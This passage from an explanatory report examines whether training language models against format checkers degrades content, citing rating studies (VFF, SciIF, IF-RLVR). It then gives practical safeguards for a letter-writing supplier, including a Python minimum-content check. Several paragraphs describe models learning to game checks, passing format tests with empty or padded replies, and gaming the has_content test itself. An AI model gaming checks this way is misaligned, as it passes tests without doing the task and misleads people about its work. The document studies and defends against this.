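Training on checkers doesn't always harm the answers. Wang and colleagues had people and GPT-4o rate LLaMA-3-8B's replies from before and after their VFF training, using 200 replies from each dataset and a scale from 0 to 5.

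| Prompts | People, before → after | GPT-4o, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VFF, one constraint | 2.52 → 3.69 | 2.73 → 4.32 |
| VFF, two constraints | 1.87 → 2.81 | 1.37 → 3.58 |
| VFF, three constraints | 1.58 → 2.10 | 1.08 → 2.27 |
| IFEval | 2.43 → 3.58 | 2.17 → 4.15 |

They conclude that training improved the content as well as the format, but the evidence on content is mixed. Each rating covers both, and on the VFF prompts the model met far more constraints after training, which could account for the whole rise in ratings. The IFEval results are stronger evidence of better content. The model's pass rate there rose by only 0.3 points, yet people rated its replies more than a point higher, so better compliance can't explain the increase. On InfoBench, however, the same model's score for general instruction following fell by five points.

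*SciIF* (2026), a benchmark for science questions, also reports no harm. Reinforcement learning with a checker raised the pass rate on single constraints from 5.0% to 11.7%, and the share of correct answers rose from 24.3% to 25.7%. On IFEval, the trained model wrote fewer preambles and shorter replies while still doing the task.

The amount and kind of training may explain the different results. VFF's first stage trains the model to imitate replies it wrote before training could reward it for gaming the check, and the whole run takes about an hour. IF-RLVR trains for many more steps and reinforces any reply that passes, including tricks the original model would almost never have produced. SciIF's gains in compliance were small, so its model may not have learned such tricks yet. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied the amount of training while holding everything else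 fixed.

### Cheap safeguards

The supplier can start with a minimum-content test that runs after the format check:

```python
import re

def has_content(body, required, minimum=25):
    for text in required:
        body = body.replace(text, " ")
    words = re.findall(r"[a-z']+", body.lower())
    return len(words) >= minimum and len(set(words)) >= len(words) / 2
```

The function removes the text that the prompt required, such as the order number and the closing line, then counts the remaining words and how many of them are different. It fails "Order 4417. The Orders Team" because too few words remain, and a letter made of repeated keywords because too few of its words are different. The supplier should set the minimum a little below the shortest good letter its staff have written. A letter about late staplers should also contain the word "stapler", which takes one more line of code to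 check.

For orders, the code can reject empty text fields and prices of zero. It can also flag any product whose name doesn't appear in the email. An employee should look at the flagged orders before the software rejects them, because a customer who writes "the usual paper" has placed a real order without naming the product.

These tests catch empty replies but miss those filled with polite padding. To find them, the supplier can run 50 test emails twice, with and without the format constraints, and give an employee each pair of replies in random order. The employee ignores the format and notes whether each reply tells the customer what they need to know. If the unconstrained reply gives the new delivery date and the constrained one doesn't, the problem is the constraint or how the model handles it. If both leave the date out, the problem is the request or the model. If the constrained replies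 keep omitting useful information that the unconstrained ones include, raising the limit from 80 words to 120 may be enough to fix it.

The result should be a single count of the letters that both pass the check and answer the customer. If 47 of the 50 pass the check but only 41 do both, the success rate is 82%, not 94%.

The same comparison is worth running on any setup that generates several replies and keeps the first that passes. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it still favors replies that pass easily, and under a strict limit those may be the ones with the least content.

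If the supplier later trains a model on its letters, it should keep at least one of these tests out of the reward. Guo and colleagues do this with their cheating patterns, because a model can learn to exploit a test that is part of the reward. For example, a model trained to pass `has_content` could learn to write 25 different words with no useful content.
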